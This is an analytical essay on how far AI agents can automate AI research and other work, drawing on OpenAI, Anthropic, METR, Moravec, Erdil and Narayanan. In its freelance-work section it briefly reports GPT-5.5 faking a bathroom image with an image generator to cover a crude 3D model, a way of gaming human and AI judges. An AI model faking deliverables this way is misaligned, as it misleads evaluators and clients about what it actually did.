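*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on November 18, 2026, is a broader record of its researchers' everyday work. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed, without human help, the tasks researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

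These are large improvements, but OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegated. If they learned which tasks were hopeless and stopped assigning them, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. They might also have given newer agents harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

A success rate of 46 per cent still leaves agents a long way from doing research alone. A project might consist of ten three-hour tasks, each depending on the one before. If an agent had a 46 per cent chance at each task and couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish the project about once in 2,400 attempts. With a 79 per cent chance at each, it would finish about once in eleven. Agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so these odds are too pessimistic, but they help explain why researchers still have to step in.

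Anthropic reports a higher figure, with Claude succeeding in 76 per cent of sessions on the company's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic groups tasks by how well defined they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long a person would need, so the figures don't show whose agents are better.

Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The lower rate was for programming, so a model that does well on general coding tests can still fail at most of the specialised programming that an AI company needs.

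OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents despite these failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. That is a lot to give up, but the question was hypothetical.

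The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-written work. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. "Helped" could have meant anything from suggesting the idea to running the experiment that revealed it. Still, this is a sign that a coding tool has begun to contribute ideas as well as code, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

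### Data and checking

If AI became good at coding because examples of code are plentiful and code is easy to check, these two factors should also help explain which research tasks it does well. The last two columns of this table are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Research task | AI's result | Public examples to learn from | How easily someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up small-scale training code | 52 times faster, where a person reaches 4 | Many | A program can do it quickly |
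| Choosing experiments with a visible score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | Many papers, few failures | A program can do it in about ten minutes |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% success | Few | Crashes are obvious, subtle faults less so |
| Writing code to serve models | 25% success | Some | Tests catch errors, but some problems need real traffic |
| Designing an AI evaluation | None useful to METR | Many | Experts have to judge it |

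How easily a task can be checked fits these results better than how much public data exists for it. AI researchers have published many benchmarks and papers explaining how they built them, yet models couldn't design one that METR wanted. Agents monitor large training runs well, even though companies have published few logs of such runs. The monitoring result may be weaker evidence, though, because OpenAI could have trained its models on its own records of old runs.

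The tasks with hidden scores are a cleaner comparison, because the models and their training data stayed the same. But a score can help a model in two ways. During reinforcement learning it determines which habits the model acquires, and during a research project it shows which of the model's experiments worked. Jaffe and Sherburn removed only the second kind of help, and their models lost about half of their efficiency even though developers had already trained them with plenty of automatic scores.

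A lack of data or of automatic checks doesn't easily explain why agents did so badly at serving code, because some serving software is public and a program can test much of the code. OpenAI's own system may be so large and unusual that public examples don't help much. The serving tasks may also have been longer than the monitoring tasks. Comparing tasks of equal length would show how much of the 54-percentage-point gap remains.

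Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. It is still unclear how much practice on checkable work helps models with such tasks. TasteVal suggests that it helps them choose experiments, while METR's results suggest that it has so far done little to help them design evaluations.

### Barnett and Erdil on the skills research needs

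In 2025, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argued that ordinary work would be worth more to automate than research. They also doubted that research could be automated much earlier than ordinary work, because it draws on many skills besides reasoning and coding. They argued that by the time AI had all of those skills, it could probably do most other work as well.

In a typical week, a senior researcher might remember why a similar plan failed in March, persuade another team to give up some of its chips, and notice that a junior colleague has misunderstood the problem. The manager of an insurance office needs much the same abilities. People will still have to do part of the research as long as AI lacks these abilities, and an AI that has them can probably run much of the insurance office too, so research would not be automated earlier than office work.

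This is a strong argument against the early *full* automation of AI research, but a weaker one against AI doing *most* of the research before it changes other office work much. Early automation requires only that. A company's agents could write the code, run the experiments and choose most of the next steps while people did the persuading and set the direction. By most counts, AI would then be doing most AI research, even if office work in industries such as insurance had hardly changed.

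AI companies can also reorganise research so that it needs fewer of these skills. An agent doesn't have to persuade a colleague that an idea is promising if it can test the idea overnight on one chip and show the score. An insurance office has less freedom to change its work, because customers and regulators expect it to follow certain procedures. But Barnett and Erdil's argument is stronger for the largest training runs. A company can't afford to try every idea at that scale, so someone still has to make a case for one of them.

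The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 were right to expect engineering to be automated first, but two years later, under TasteVal's conditions, models could also choose experiments better than experts. Barnett and Erdil's list of missing skills may shrink in the same way, since it describes what models couldn't do at a particular time.

Anthropic argues instead that AI can advance the field without much of the judgement it lacks. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic calls this "exactly the kind of workflow Claude now excels at". If choosing a direction took 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, the same people could direct 20 times as much work. Anthropic adds that AI may eventually acquire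 research judgement too, just as it learned to explain jokes.

Anthropic doesn't measure how much of AI progress is incremental, and it benefits if people believe that Claude can do most of the work. TasteVal offers some support for the idea that much of the progress is incremental, because the human experts also relied mainly on combining known methods. But small improvements require judgement too, because a company may have hundreds to choose from before an expensive training run, and some may do harm when combined even if each helps on its own.

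The reply therefore depends on whether the agents' small improvements keep working in large models. Anthropic's supervision project is a discouraging example, while OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra is more hopeful. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how many of each new model's improvements came from agents, and how often agents' ideas failed at full scale compared with human researchers' ideas.

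## Is some work harder for AI however much effort goes into it?

AI may write code better than it designs evaluations because some work is harder for a machine to learn, whoever pays for the training. The best-known version of this idea is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

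### Moravec's explanation

*Mobile Robots* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a wheeled machine with a television camera that moved one metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move. It took about five hours to cross a large room. Programs that played games or proved theorems, by contrast, had worked nearly as well as people almost on the first try. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) reports that Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but that the best robot for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

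Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has organised large parts of the brain to do both efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. We admire skill at chess, which most people find difficult, but don't notice how good we are at seeing because everyone can do it.

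He also tried to measure the difference. In 1984 he estimated that the visual part of the brain does the equivalent of 10,000 retinal operations a second, while a typical computer took two minutes to do one. He concluded that computer vision was 100,000 times too slow, although his figures multiply to 1.2 million. He thought matching the whole brain would take a computer a million times more powerful, and he expected one in about twenty years because computing power per dollar was growing a thousandfold each decade. Correcting the error would have added only about four years to his forecast.

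Computers did become that powerful, but a lack of computing power was only part of the problem. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that a single H100 chip has about as much raw processing power as a human brain, yet people are still much better at many physical tasks.

The paradox also leaves open which desk job AI will automate first. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) expected people to keep doing construction, repair, cleaning and transport even if computers took over most information work. But AI research and bookkeeping are both information work, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

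### Erdil's version

Erdil's argument starts from the small size of the human genome. Storing the brain's 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take about 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times Erdil's figure for the whole genome. Evolution therefore can't have stored a trained brain in our genes. It could only improve the brain's design and its way of learning, and each person then learns from experience.

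Training one of today's leading models uses at least roughly as much computation as a human brain performs by age 30, and far more data. Erdil infers that where people still do better, the brain must have a better way of learning. Evolution is most likely to have found one for skills that are both old and important for survival. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well when others communicate badly, so evolution improved it much less than eyesight.

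Erdil suggests predicting which jobs AI will automate first by comparing typical workers with the best ones after equal training. Evolution has left people with much the same ability to walk, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. A large gap suggests that evolution hasn't optimised the skill and that AI may acquire it early. Erdil's early candidates include software engineering, the abstract reasoning in AI research, digital art, and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work takes dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists aren't in this later group, although they also work in person.

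Because this forecast refers to "abstract reasoning", it is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's argument against early automation, made a few months later, that research also takes many other skills. The forecast's success with software is weak evidence, since coding was already ahead by December 2024.

The comparison also works badly for bookkeeping. The best bookkeeper may be only slightly better than a typical one, because a set of accounts can't be more than correct. Bookkeeping would therefore count as hard to automate by Erdil's measure, even though the small gap has nothing to do with evolution. Erdil acknowledges that the measure doesn't always work and recommends it as one signal among several.

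### Measuring difficulty

Four other quantities are easier to measure than evolutionary history: how many examples a model needs, how long the task is, how costly and slow feedback is, and how much context nobody has written down. The entries below are rough judgements about three jobs.

| | Programming | Plumbing | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Trillions of tokens of public code | Manuals and videos, but few records of touch or force | Public textbooks, mostly private ledgers |
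| Length | Minutes to months | An hour to several days | Minutes for an entry, a year for full accounts |
| Feedback | Often seconds, for a few cents | Minutes to years, and practice uses up parts | Immediate for totals, months for some judgements |
| Unwritten context | Some, though code and bug reports record a lot | What is behind the wall | What the owner meant a payment to cover |

Researchers can measure how many examples a model needs by adding data and testing it again, as Giagnorio and colleagues did with the programming language Gleam. The same experiment would be much harder in plumbing, because adding more manuals wouldn't teach a model how hard a plumber can turn a wrench before a fitting starts to crack.

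Task length matters because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, but it explains little about why some jobs are harder for AI than others. OpenAI's agents completed about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a long task at a computer can be easier for AI than a short physical one, such as replacing a tap, which a plumber can do in an hour.

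Some feedback in bookkeeping is as good as in programming. A program can immediately compare a ledger with a bank statement. But if the bookkeeper records a van repair as the purchase of a new asset, the totals still agree, and an auditor may not notice the mistake until the following year.

Unwritten context is the hardest of the four to measure. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. One could try to measure it by giving a competent newcomer only the written records and counting the questions they have to ask. A programmer joining a well-run project could find many of the answers in the code, the tests and old bug reports, but a bookkeeper with a box of receipts might have to ask the owner to explain half of them.

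AI research tasks vary widely in how hard they are to automate. Speeding up training code is much like other programming. Choosing an idea for a $100 million training run may well be harder to automate than bookkeeping, because there are few precedents, feedback is very expensive, and the choice depends on a lot of context that senior staff carry in their heads.

### Simple questions that strong models get wrong

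If some abilities are inherently hard for AI, models should remain weak at them while improving at other things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such weaknesses with 544 questions that most people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. By then AI had helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, so the contrast is much like Moravec's.

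The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and four closely related versions of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text.

The 73 per cent depends partly on how many of the questions use images, so it doesn't show by itself that images are harder. Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and if the failure would look absurd. Selecting questions this way helps to find weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are.

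The result for longer reasoning is more informative. A model that has miscounted the mugs can reason at length and still reach the wrong answer, because the mistake came before the reasoning. *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct a spatial arrangement from a picture, supports this explanation. The models' most common error was misperceiving the image, followed by faulty reasoning.

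Looking at an image for longer doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images and asked each question three times. The best model was right all three times on 103 of 161 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher. The two models differ in other ways, however, so Sonnet might have scored lower if it had used the tools less.

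Some visual mistakes are also very consistent. In an example from *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by the AI company Elorian, three leading models had to judge whether the chains in a photograph of horses pulling ploughs were bearing the drag. The chains were taut, but all three models answered on every attempt that they hung slack. A plumber similarly has to judge whether a pipe is carrying weight. Elorian picked its examples to illustrate the test, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

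None of this proves that the weakness would survive more training. Longer reasoning uses more computing power while a model answers, but doesn't change what the model has learned to see. Among twelve representative models in Kelly and colleagues' exam, scores for consistent answers ranged from 19 to 92 per cent, so better models are far more reliable at these simple tasks. The five best could solve every group of questions within four tries, which means they often had the ability but failed to use it consistently.

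Poor vision matters much less in AI research than in plumbing. An agent can check whether a training run is going well by reading the scores as numbers instead of looking at a graph. If vision remains a weakness, it will greatly delay the automation of physical work, slightly delay that of bookkeeping when receipts arrive as photographs, and hardly delay that of most AI research.

### The selection objection

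In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan objected that nobody had tested Moravec's paradox. To test it, he writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology), researchers would have to take a broad sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. He thinks the pattern seems obvious only because AI researchers ignore the tasks in half of the graph.

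Suppose there are 400 tasks, divided equally into four groups. The first group is easy for both people and AI, such as playing noughts and crosses, and the second is hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The third is easy for people but hard for AI, and the fourth is the reverse. Across all 400 tasks, knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether it is easy for AI, because half of the tasks that people find easy are hard for AI. But researchers find the first group boring and the second hopeless. If they discuss only the other 200 tasks, every one that is easy for people is hard for AI, so the paradox seems to hold without exception.

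The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* adds that human ability covers only a narrow part of any scale of difficulty. Most tasks are far too easy or far too hard for people, for computers or for both. Progress occasionally makes people and machines closely matched on a few tasks, and those tasks attract attention for a while.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed settings with fixed rules, but they failed in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense. Vision was once the standard example of a task that is hard for AI, but computer vision improved abruptly around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. The main ideas behind those networks predated Moravec's book.

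Narayanan suggests that the lack of a verifier may be holding back AI's reasoning in fields like law. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments as quickly and accurately. Models did worse on the TasteVal tasks with hidden scores, which fits this suggestion.

A reader commented on the essay that computers may do well in formal settings because people invented both. For instance, video game data is easier to analyse than football data because the game's software limits what players can do and records every variable. This would explain why programming suits AI without referring to evolution. AI would also suit the formal parts of bookkeeping, since people invented those rules too.

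The selection objection is weaker when the question is about jobs. Employers rarely pay anyone to play noughts and crosses or to do something impossible, so a comparison of paid jobs leaves out such tasks for reasons unrelated to AI researchers' interests. The comparison could still show that jobs needing perception and dexterity are harder to automate, but someone would have to choose the jobs before looking at how well AI does them. *Humanity's First Exam* can't serve as that test because it selects questions that models have failed.

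### Difficulty as a price

Developers can often pay to overcome the shortages of data or automatic checks that make some work harder for AI. Erdil thinks a lack of good data is the only obstacle to automating the abstract parts of research, and expects paid experts and synthetic data to remove it. In 1991, Moravec imagined something similar for robots. Before cooking beef Stroganoff, a robot would rehearse in a simulated kitchen, and each time its simulated elbow hit a cabinet, the software would make that movement less likely. He warned that good simulators would take "a large community of patient researchers" to build.

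An invented example shows how a job can be expensive for AI to learn without being impossible. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts, and the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. The $7.50 for programming comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu's assumptions about computing costs, and the other figures are made up.

| Practice | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Cost of one success |
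|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | $7.50 | 2% | $375 |
| Bookkeeping | $12 | 1% | $1,200 |
| Plumbing with a real robot | $40 | 0.1% | $40,000 |
| Plumbing in a simulator | $5 | 0.1% | $5,000 |

If the simulator cost $35 million to build, it would pay for itself after 1,000 successes, provided the skills learned in it also worked on real pipes. The price of a real success would then fall as the robot improved. At a 2 per cent success rate, it would be $2,000 instead of $40,000.

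If inherent difficulty only makes a job more expensive to automate, the order in which jobs are automated also depends on developers' priorities. A developer with enough money and a strong enough reason could automate plumbing before an easier job that nobody had paid to automate. If plumbing were impossible for AI, by contrast, it would stay near the end of the order whatever developers did.

More effort can't remove some limits, such as the years it can take to learn whether a research programme has succeeded. Mathematicians also have strong reasons to believe that no computer, however well trained, can quickly find exact solutions to every case of certain problems. But, as Narayanan notes, researchers work on easier, approximate versions of these problems, and an approximate solution is good enough for most jobs.

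The price also has to be estimated in advance, or the idea can explain any result. If a developer spent $1 billion on training AI to do bookkeeping and it still couldn't, someone could say that the true price was $2 billion. If they had forecast how much a given improvement should cost in each job before the training began, the results could show that the forecast was wrong.

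## Can training effort be told apart from difficulty?

Outsiders see mainly the results of training, which make it hard to separate effort from difficulty. Developers prefer work where they expect quick success, so the easiest work tends to get the most training. Similarly, the better health of people who exercise doesn't show how much exercise helps, because healthy people also find exercise easier. Forecasts made before training begins would help to separate effort from difficulty, but AI developers have published none.

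### A worked example

Suppose AI needs 100 units of training effort to automate coding and 150 to automate legal work. Developers put 10 units a year into coding and 3 into law, so coding takes 10 years and law takes 50. Law takes five times as long because it needs 1.5 times as much effort and gets only 30% as much each year. If law also got 10 units a year, it would take 15 years, so 35 of the 40 extra years come from developers' choices.

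But developers may have put little effort into law because it looked hard. Suppose they give half as much effort to a job twice as hard. Law's difficulty alone would then reduce its effort to 6.7 units a year, and law would take 22.5 years, 2.25 times as long as coding. Other reasons, such as weaker demand, would account for the remaining factor of 2.2. Difficulty explains more of the gap if effort falls more sharply as difficulty rises.

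| How much effort falls when difficulty doubles | Part of the gap due to difficulty | Part due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| By half | 2.25 times | 2.2 times |
| By three-quarters | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
| By seven-eighths | 5.1 times | 1.0 times |

In all four rows, law needs 150 units, gets 3 a year and takes 50 years, so complete records of spending and results would fit every row equally well. Telling the rows apart would require knowing why developers spent so little on law.

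A company deciding whether to automate law can ignore this problem. At 10 units a year, automating law would take 15 years, regardless of why it was neglected earlier. The reason matters for explaining why coding came first and for predicting what developers will do if their incentives stay the same.

Real observers don't know the 100 or the 150 either. After ten years, AI can do the coding and law has received 30 units. An observer could tell only that law needs more than 30 units, which might mean 31 or 3,000.

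### Mathematics

The most informative fields are those where training effort, data and ease of checking are not all high or all low. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Field | Training effort | Data | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | High, despite little revenue | Many published problems and proofs | Answer keys and proof-checking software | Very fast progress |
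| Self-driving cars | Very high, mostly from car and robotaxi companies | Huge private driving records | Serious mistakes are rare and costly | Slow but steady progress |
| Freelance and office work | Low at first, then rising | Many finished documents, few records of the work | Experts and rubrics | Low scores, then rapid gains |
| Creative writing | Unknown | Enormous | Readers disagree | No agreed measure |

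Hardly anyone pays for mathematical proofs, so revenue can't be the main reason AI became good at them. Kourabi and Patel say developers began this kind of training with mathematics problems because those are easy to grade. Software can compare answers with a key, and it can check a proof line by line if the proof is in a formal language.

AI progress in mathematics was very fast. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons on practice versions of AIME, an American mathematics contest, were doubling about every three months. AI then advanced in research mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that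 year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that the prediction had failed, though the case was more ambiguous on a closer look. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI can advance quickly in a field with few customers. It is much weaker evidence that how easy a field is for AI matters more than how much effort developers put into it, because developers also worked hard on mathematics. According to Kourabi and Patel, the OpenAI model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad benefited from large amounts of mathematics and code data.

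Developers had other reasons to choose mathematics. Winning a gold medal or proving a famous theorem brings publicity and helps attract staff, and a company may hope that training on proofs will improve a model's reasoning in other subjects. Ease of checking may have both made training more effective and led developers to do more of it.

A field that is just as easy to check but has no prestige would help to separate these explanations. School timetabling is one candidate, since a program can tell at once whether a timetable gives a teacher two classes at the same time. If models had improved at timetabling as fast as at mathematics, without much direct training, that would favour ease of checking over prestige as the explanation.

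### The same work at different companies

Comparing developers is another way to hold difficulty constant, because programming is equally hard whichever company trains the model. Lee makes this comparison in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics.

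Difficulty can't explain why Astra was two points ahead overall but three points behind in software. The five-point swing is fairly large on this scale, where Astra's overall lead over another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was four points. The most likely cause is a difference in what the companies trained their models to do. But the companies also differ in their private data and methods, so training effort may not explain the whole swing.

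OpenAI's weakness in software engineering seems to have lasted. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, although OpenAI had told its staff to focus on coding eight months earlier. The company's training effort may have changed less than that speech implied, or the change may take longer to affect its models. Either way, a company's stated priorities are a poor measure of its effort.

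### Self-driving cars

Companies have spent many billions of dollars on self-driving cars over more than a decade, but progress has been slow. METR estimated a time horizon for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software from a website's data on how far the cars go before a person takes over. METR counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. On this measure, the horizon doubled only about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software, science questions and mathematics contests.

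Part of a task's difficulty comes from how reliably people expect it to be done. Suppose a self-driving car needs help at random, on average once every ten hours of driving. It would complete about 95 per cent of half-hour trips unaided, which isn't reliable enough to drive safely without somebody at the wheel. A coding agent with the same success rate would be very useful, because a programmer can run the tests and throw away the failures.

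To finish 999 trips in 1,000 unaided, the car would need to drive for about 500 hours between failures, 50 times as long as before. That is between five and six doublings. At Tesla's rate they would take more than nine years, whereas a field whose horizon doubled every four months would need less than two.

Self-driving is strong evidence that money alone doesn't determine which work AI learns first. Driving is a physical skill, so its slow progress also fits Moravec's paradox. But self-driving differs from coding in several other ways. Different companies did most of the work on self-driving, much of it before today's training methods existed, and a car's computer has to react in a fraction of a second using chips that fit in the car. A developer can also let a coding agent fail a million times overnight, but can't do the same with a car on a public road, and a simulator helps only to the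 extent that it resembles real driving.

Tesla's record doesn't measure how hard driving is, either. METR thinks Waymo, Google's sister company, is probably far ahead. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, before self-driving earned significant revenue, though METR says it is unclear how to interpret the claim. If one company is far ahead of another on the same roads, progress depends on methods and choices as well as on the difficulty of driving. Estimating how much it costs to improve at driving would require comparing each company's spending with its yearly improvement.

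### Freelance and office work

Freelance work is closer to a test of what happens when developers turn to a neglected field. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark made from real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. In October 2025, the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects.

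Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 per cent. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The timing is consistent with the idea that training effort mattered. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that developers were spending more on photography, music and design, and that Anthropic was expanding beyond code. Agents that operate ordinary software had been a high priority for Anthropic for some time. Many of the benchmark's projects need these skills.

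However, the scores would probably have risen a lot without any special effort. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client accepts it only if all ten are good enough. An agent that gets each part right 69 per cent of the time would succeed at about 2.5 per cent of such projects, and one that gets each part right 91.5 per cent of the time would succeed at about 41 per cent. General progress might be enough to raise the success rate on each part by a third, which in this example makes success on the whole project about sixteen times as likely.

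The testers also changed how they ran the agents. For its July results, the Center for AI Safety gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. This new setup probably explains some of the rise from the previous record of 4.2 per cent. The later doubling from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is better evidence of a better model, because both models used the new setup. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50, but mainly because it cost more to run.

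Checking agents' work is still a problem. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators gave it 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model was crude. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, which takes the same software skills that agents lack. If a judge that misses such fakes were used to supply training rewards, it would encourage more of them.

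Estimates of how hard office work is for AI can also differ by a factor of nearly thirty, depending on which jobs a test includes. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The tasks include filing an invented person's tax return and preparing slides for a resort, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2's work was as good or better about 71 per cent of the time. The same model scored only 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

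Later results are also hard to interpret. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 was still ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which a judge evaluates the finished work. Yet Fable 5.2 had scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects. So its large gain in freelance projects did not extend to every kind of office work.

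High scores on either benchmark don't mean that AI can do the whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models reached the standard expected of an employee.

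AI systems have improved quickly at office work since developers began to focus on it, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from that focus. The Remote Labor Index could provide a partial answer. If developers revealed which kinds of project they had bought training tasks for, researchers could check whether scores on those projects rose faster than scores on the others.

### Creative writing

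Fiction would be a good way to compare the importance of data and automatic checking. Models can learn from an enormous supply of novels and stories, but no program can tell whether an ending is moving. If AI wrote excellent fiction after little training specific to it, that would suggest plentiful examples can make up for the lack of automatic checking.

Progress in writing prose is hard to measure for the same reason that training for it is hard to score. The only available evidence is scattered impressions of related tasks, such as Mowshowitz's remark that Opus 5.5 is "actively better" at editing than the more powerful Fable 5.2. One person's preference proves little, but it raises the possibility that skill with prose doesn't rise along with technical skill.

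Researchers could pay several hundred readers to compare unlabelled stories from each year's leading models. This would show whether readers preferred the newer stories, but a model that writes a good two-page story may still be unable to write a novel. The result would be hard to interpret until developers said how much they had trained their models on fiction.

### Time horizons in different fields

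METR's 2025 comparison tried to put many kinds of work on one scale. It used nine existing benchmarks, plus the Tesla data. For most of them it fitted a curve in which

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds of success are zero, which means a 50 per cent chance. METR assumed a β of about 0.6 for benchmarks that published only an overall score. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65 per cent of half-hour tasks and 35 per cent of two-hour tasks.

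Software, science questions and mathematics contests had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter, at roughly one to three minutes, but grew at a similar rate. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) reports a similar pattern for tasks that involved attacking computer systems, where the best models had a horizon of about six minutes in June 2025, doubling about every five months.

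If AI ability grows at the same rate in two fields, a large gap in ability amounts to a modest gap in time. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. That is close to METR's estimate of how far computer use was behind software. If the growth rates stayed equal, computer use would reach each level of ability about two years after software did, so there would be no long period in which AI could do AI research and almost nothing else.

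These parallel trends can't show whether the gap between fields comes from difficulty or neglect. General progress may raise every field at the same pace, with difficulty affecting only the starting points, but differences in effort could produce the same pattern. Suppose developers put 10, 20 and then 40 units of effort a year into coding, and 1, 2 and then 4 into computer use. If the horizon were proportional to effort, both fields' horizons would double every year, and coding's would always be ten times as long. A sudden increase in effort in one field would be more informative. If effort drives the horizon, growth in that field should speed up while growth elsewhere stays the same.

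Some of the gap may also have come from clumsy tools. In one computer-use benchmark, more than 75 per cent of sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicks seem likely to take fairly little work to fix, but they weren't the whole problem, because agents did just as badly on another benchmark where they could read a web page's underlying text.

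METR warns that its estimates for individual benchmarks are noisy. Several benchmarks had no record of how long people took, so METR's Kwa estimated some of these times from his own experience with contests and practice problems. Models also improve more easily on benchmarks than on ordinary work, because benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score. People may build benchmarks mainly for fields where progress is about to happen. The comparison mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States.

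More recent data can't settle whether the gap has shrunk. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed that the horizon for software doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best coding models now exceed that limit.

The task-length scale doesn't work for the Remote Labor Index, where models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. They can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is evidence against using task length to measure difficulty outside programming and similar fields.

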